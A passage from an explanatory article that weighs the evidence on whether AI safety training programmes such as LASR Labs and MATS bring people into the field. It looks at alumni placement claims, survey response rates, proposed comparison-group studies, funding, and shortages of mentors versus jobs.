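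Yat Long Lo, another of Schroeder de Witt's master's students, won the Tony Hoare Prize for the best thesis on Oxford's MSc in Computer Science, according to MATS. The lab lists this prize and a workshop best paper award among its students' achievements, but does not name the paper.

His more recent MATS fellows have stayed closer to multi-agent security. Ben Hagag and William Anderson have written another paper with him and Srija Chakraborty, the research manager who helped with their earlier project. The paper presents Orbit, a framework for testing the safety and security of multi-agent systems. Rose and colleagues plan to add HELIOS to Orbit so that developers can check how well they could monitor a group of agents before deploying it.

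## Does this training bring people into AI safety work?

Most people who finish programmes such as LASR and MATS seem to go on to work in AI safety. It is much less clear how many would have done so anyway, because the programmes have not published comparisons with similar people who did not take part.

### The route into the field

Field-builders, who try to bring more people into a field and improve their skills, often think of the route as a pipeline. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes the usual stages. Someone hears about the risks of advanced AI from a video, a book or a student group, and starts to take them seriously after meeting other people who do. They then take an introductory course and perhaps a machine learning bootcamp. Next they join LASR or MATS and do a supervised project, which usually leads to a paper. The paper helps them get a job or a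 doctoral place.

Many people skip some of these stages. For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships on LinkedIn, including MATS but not LASR. Only 12.4% had done another AI safety fellowship first, though people may leave less prestigious ones off their profiles.

A university supervisor can train people at two stages, the project and the doctorate. At the project stage, a master's thesis can serve the same purpose as a short programme, as it may have for Linas Nasvytis. Chandler Smith began a doctorate under Schroeder de Witt after MATS.

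Supervisors also write references, which matter a lot in this field. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025 and found that employers relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate or on the word of a trusted colleague. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors praise all their students. A professor whom AI safety employers already know can therefore help a student more than an equally good professor from outside their circle.

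### LASR's own figures

In October 2024, LASR Labs reported that participants in its latest round rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.25 out of 10 on average. It also reported a net promoter score of +75 (the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below). LASR did not say how many people answered. The round produced five papers from teams of three or four, so there were probably no more than 20 participants, and one person answering 8 instead of 9 would have lowered the score by at least 5 points. The ratings show that participants liked the programme, but they came too soon after the round to show how it affected anyone's career.

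Workshops at NeurIPS accepted all five LASR papers from 2024, according to Riggs and colleagues, and four of the five teams from 2023 got papers into workshops or conferences. In its call for the January 2027 round, LASR Labs also reports three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, including one that the organisers selected for a talk, and a best paper award at a workshop of ICML, another large machine learning conference. Main conferences are harder to get into than workshops, so this is good evidence that LASR teams can do strong research. But LASR does not say how many papers its teams submitted, and some of the credit belongs to the supervisors. Publishing a paper also doesn't show that its authors stayed in AI safety.

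The most important figure is the share of alumni who go on to work in AI safety or security. LASR Labs' call for summer 2025 named some of its alumni's employers but gave no percentage. By September 2025, LASR was telling applicants that the share was 90%. It repeated that figure in its call for summer 2026 and again in its call for January 2027, although more people had finished the programme by then.

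LASR does not explain how it calculated the 90% figure. It may have counted all its alumni or only those it could reach. If it had 60 alumni, traced 40 and found 36 in the field, then 90% of those it traced would be in the field, but the share of all alumni could be as low as 60%. It is also unclear whether the figure includes doctoral students or people who left after a three-month contract. The September 2025 call gave the 90% figure and then added that "many more" alumni had stayed with their supervisors or were doing doctorates, which is hard to reconcile with only 10% remaining.

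Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it does not measure LASR's effect. LASR selects people with strong technical skills and recommends its programme to those who want to join an AI safety team within a year. Many of them would probably have entered the field another way.

### What other evidence is there?

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist from outside the field, reviews what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters found LASR's 90% figure only in recruitment posts, and LASR had published no impact report.

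In 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes. It was answered by 72 people, or 46% of the alumni. Of these, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently. That is about 56 people, or 36% of all alumni. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't answer were doing this work, to 90%, if all of them were.

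More recently, MATS has said that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Clay also estimates about 80% for his nine fellowships, but he warns against relying on that figure. He could only count people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. He also decided quickly which jobs counted as AI safety.

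These figures suggest that most alumni stay in the field, at least for a while. It is harder to know what they would have done without the training. In the MATS survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and as Thomas-Walters points out, people that keen are the most likely to have got into the field on their own.

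AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into mentored project teams, paid for an outside assessment. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. This can't be compared directly with LASR's 90%, because the camp introduces newcomers to the field, while LASR takes people who are nearly ready for a job. Holton and Yagudin also cautioned that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so even those who became researchers may not have needed it.

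### The programmes' reply

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster. On this view, a fellow who would have found a safety job anyway still benefits if MATS helps them find one sooner. In the alumni survey, 10% said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Kidd also said that the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results, so funders may know more about its impact than is public.

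Others in the discussion suggested admitting some applicants by lottery, which would give the clearest answer. Kidd thought the drawbacks were too great. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he does not want to weaken a cohort for a study.

Thomas-Walters had proposed avoiding this problem by comparing applicants who just got a place with those who just missed one. Programmes already score their applicants, and these two groups are probably about equally good. A researcher could look up both groups 18 months later. If 80% of those who just got in were working in AI safety, compared with 60% of those who just missed, the programme's effect would be about 20 percentage points for people near the cut-off. LASR takes too few people for a reliable result by itself, so several programmes would have to pool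 their data.

A contributor who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, objected that this method leaves out the people who matter most. He expects the best three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and those three are far from the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

Both points are reasonable, and they concern different decisions. A funder could use a study of applicants near the cut-off to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the whole programme is worth having. Such a study would still be far better than asking alumni what they think would have happened otherwise. ML4Good has since published its own impact assessment and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

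### Where his students and mentees went

Schroeder de Witt's entry on the MATS site, in a copy from May 2024, gives the positions that four of his students and mentees held at the time:

| Name | Position in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Linas Nasvytis | Research fellow in psychology and machine learning at Harvard University |
| Yat Long Lo | Dyson Robot Learning Lab |
| Khaulat Abdulhakeem | Master's student in education data science at Stanford University |
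| Eshaan Agrawal | ORISE fellow at the US Department of Energy |

None of these is obviously an AI safety position, but job titles don't always show what people work on. In the same year, Nasvytis published his paper on detecting unfamiliar conditions, which is safety research. The list is also more than two years old, and any of the four may have changed jobs since.

These four examples don't show what share of his mentees enter the field. He chose them for a page meant to attract applicants, so he may have picked the most impressive careers rather than typical ones, and he doesn't say how many people he had mentored. Four people would be too few even if picked at random. If 40% of his mentees went into AI safety, there would still be a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that none of the four did.

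The people who did stay, such as Smith and William Anderson, are not a representative sample either, because they are easy to find through their publications on multi-agent security or their profiles on AI safety sites. A fair count would start from a full list of the people Schroeder de Witt has supervised.

### Who pays for it

Open Philanthropy recommended £230,010 to fund training at LASR. At LASR's current stipend, that would pay for roughly one round, not counting staff, food or offices.

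The reasoning behind such grants is that a person who brings one equally able friend into the field roughly doubles their own lifetime contribution. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, makes this argument and supports it with a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's team funded. University groups were named most often, by 25%, and MATS by only 2%.

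The low figure for MATS is not very informative, because the survey mostly covers influences from 2020 to 2022 and MATS only began in the winter of 2021–22. The 60% may also be unreliable, because the funder ran the survey and found some of the respondents through organisations that do this kind of work. The funder also surveyed mainly people who had entered the field, so the results can't show how many others went through the same programmes and left.

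The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded £166,370 to Jakob Foerster and Schroeder de Witt for 2021 to 2023. The grant helped Foerster set up a research group at Oxford, the Foerster Lab for AI Research, and paid for its first postdoctoral researcher, Schroeder de Witt. It was not a grant for training students, but it supported him early in his career, and he now runs his own lab.

His larger awards are for research. According to his University of Oxford profile, he has a research fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering as well as the one from Schmidt Sciences. He will also take up an Open Fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. He has raised more than £3.5 million as sole principal investigator, about 15 times LASR's grant. Some of this money may pay for people he trains, but he does not publish a breakdown.

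### More supervisors, or more jobs?

Teichman's interviews provide the best case for having more supervisors. His interviewees said plenty of talented junior researchers want to enter the field, but organisations have too few senior people to guide them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision and turn promising candidates away. Kidd likewise finds strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. Both work for a programme that depends on mentors, and Teichman calls his findings a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. But employers have no obvious reason to invent a shortage.

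The opposing worry is that the programmes already train more juniors than the field can employ. Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Thomas-Walters concludes that if this is about right, junior researchers are probably the field's least pressing shortage. The field does not grow when a graduate gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken.

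There are some signs that fellows have trouble finding jobs. In Clay's data, 11.1% of fellows went on to another fellowship. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* calls this "fellowship hopping" and notes that most of these people are also applying for jobs, which can be hard to get. Kidd sees little wrong with it and compares it to a student doing several internships. AI may make junior jobs scarcer, since Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

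These views overlap, since Żurek agrees that senior mentors are scarce. She thinks new programmes would still be useful if they aimed at more senior people or at roles that employers can't fill. The field seems to need people who can choose a good research question and eventually supervise others. Some of Teichman's interviewees said that a three-month project is often too short even to tell whether someone can work independently.

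This is an argument for doctoral supervision in particular. A doctorate gives a student several years to learn to run their own research, and gives the supervisor time to judge whether they can. An extra supervisor on a short programme would mostly add to the number of juniors looking for work. But doctorates are slow. A student who starts in 2026 will probably finish around 2030, which is too late to help if Kidd is right about how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive.
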